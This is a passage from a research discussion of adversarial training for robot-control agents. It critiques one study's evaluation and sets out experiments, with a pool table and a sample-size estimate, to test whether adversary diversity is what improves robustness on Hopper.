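One weakness of the study is that Andam and colleagues used the full set of attackers both to choose each defence's training settings and to measure the final results. They treated every method the same way, but holding some attackers back for the final test would avoid the problem. The test also takes a lot of compute, about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot for the six defences.

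### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Fixed adversaries, like the fixed partners in PopGen, would let a researcher change one factor at a time. The researcher would first train many adversaries for Hopper from different random starts, with the same amount of data for each. They would then run each adversary against the same frozen agent, trained without adversaries, and record the returns, the states visited and the adversary's actions. They would use these records to pick five adversaries that do equal harm but behave differently, and check the differences against the same-adversary control.

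New agents then train from scratch against pools with five slots for adversaries. The adversaries no longer learn, and every agent trains for the same number of simulated steps.

| Pool | Explanation it tests | Prediction if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one adversary | Baseline | |
| Five distinct adversaries of equal strength | Variety | More robust than the baseline |
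| Five copies of the most harmful adversary in the collection | A better chance of a strong adversary | More robust than the baseline |
| Five copies of an early snapshot, from a fifth of the way through training | Weaker adversaries | More robust than the baseline |
| One adversary at five strengths, with the same average harm as the baseline | A softer objective | More robust than the baseline |

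The baseline should train the agent against copies of a single adversary, with a separate run for each of the five distinct adversaries. If training against copies of one makes the agent as robust as training against all five together, the benefit comes from that attack and not from diversity.

Adversaries that do equal harm to one frozen agent may not do equal harm to others, as Kazari and Dán's severity bands showed. The researcher should therefore freeze the new agents several times during training and measure the harm again each time. If the distinct adversaries do more harm than the copies, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of variety.

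The researcher then trains new attackers against each finished agent, using the same wide search over training settings for every agent. The lowest return in such a search is partly due to chance, so the researcher should run the strongest attackers again on fresh episodes before comparing agents.

Ten runs per pool would probably be too few. If the standard deviation of returns between runs is about 650, as it seemed to be for RAP on Hopper, detecting a difference of 500 in mean return between two pools four times out of five takes about 27 runs per pool.

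Fixed adversaries can't respond when the agent adapts, so a second experiment would let them learn. It needs three versions with the same total amount of simulation:

1. One adversary that learns from all the episodes. This is equivalent to five exact copies that share their data.
2. One adversary that learns from only a fifth of the episodes.
3. Five adversaries from separate random starts, each of which learns from its own fifth, as in RAP.

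If the five separate adversaries produce a more robust agent than either single one, the next step is to run them against the frozen agent from the first experiment and measure their diversity. If they score no higher than the same-adversary control, that would suggest something other than variety made the agent more robust. Distinct adversaries could also do best in the first experiment while separate random starts bring no benefit in the second. Variety would then be worth having, but random starts would not produce enough of it.
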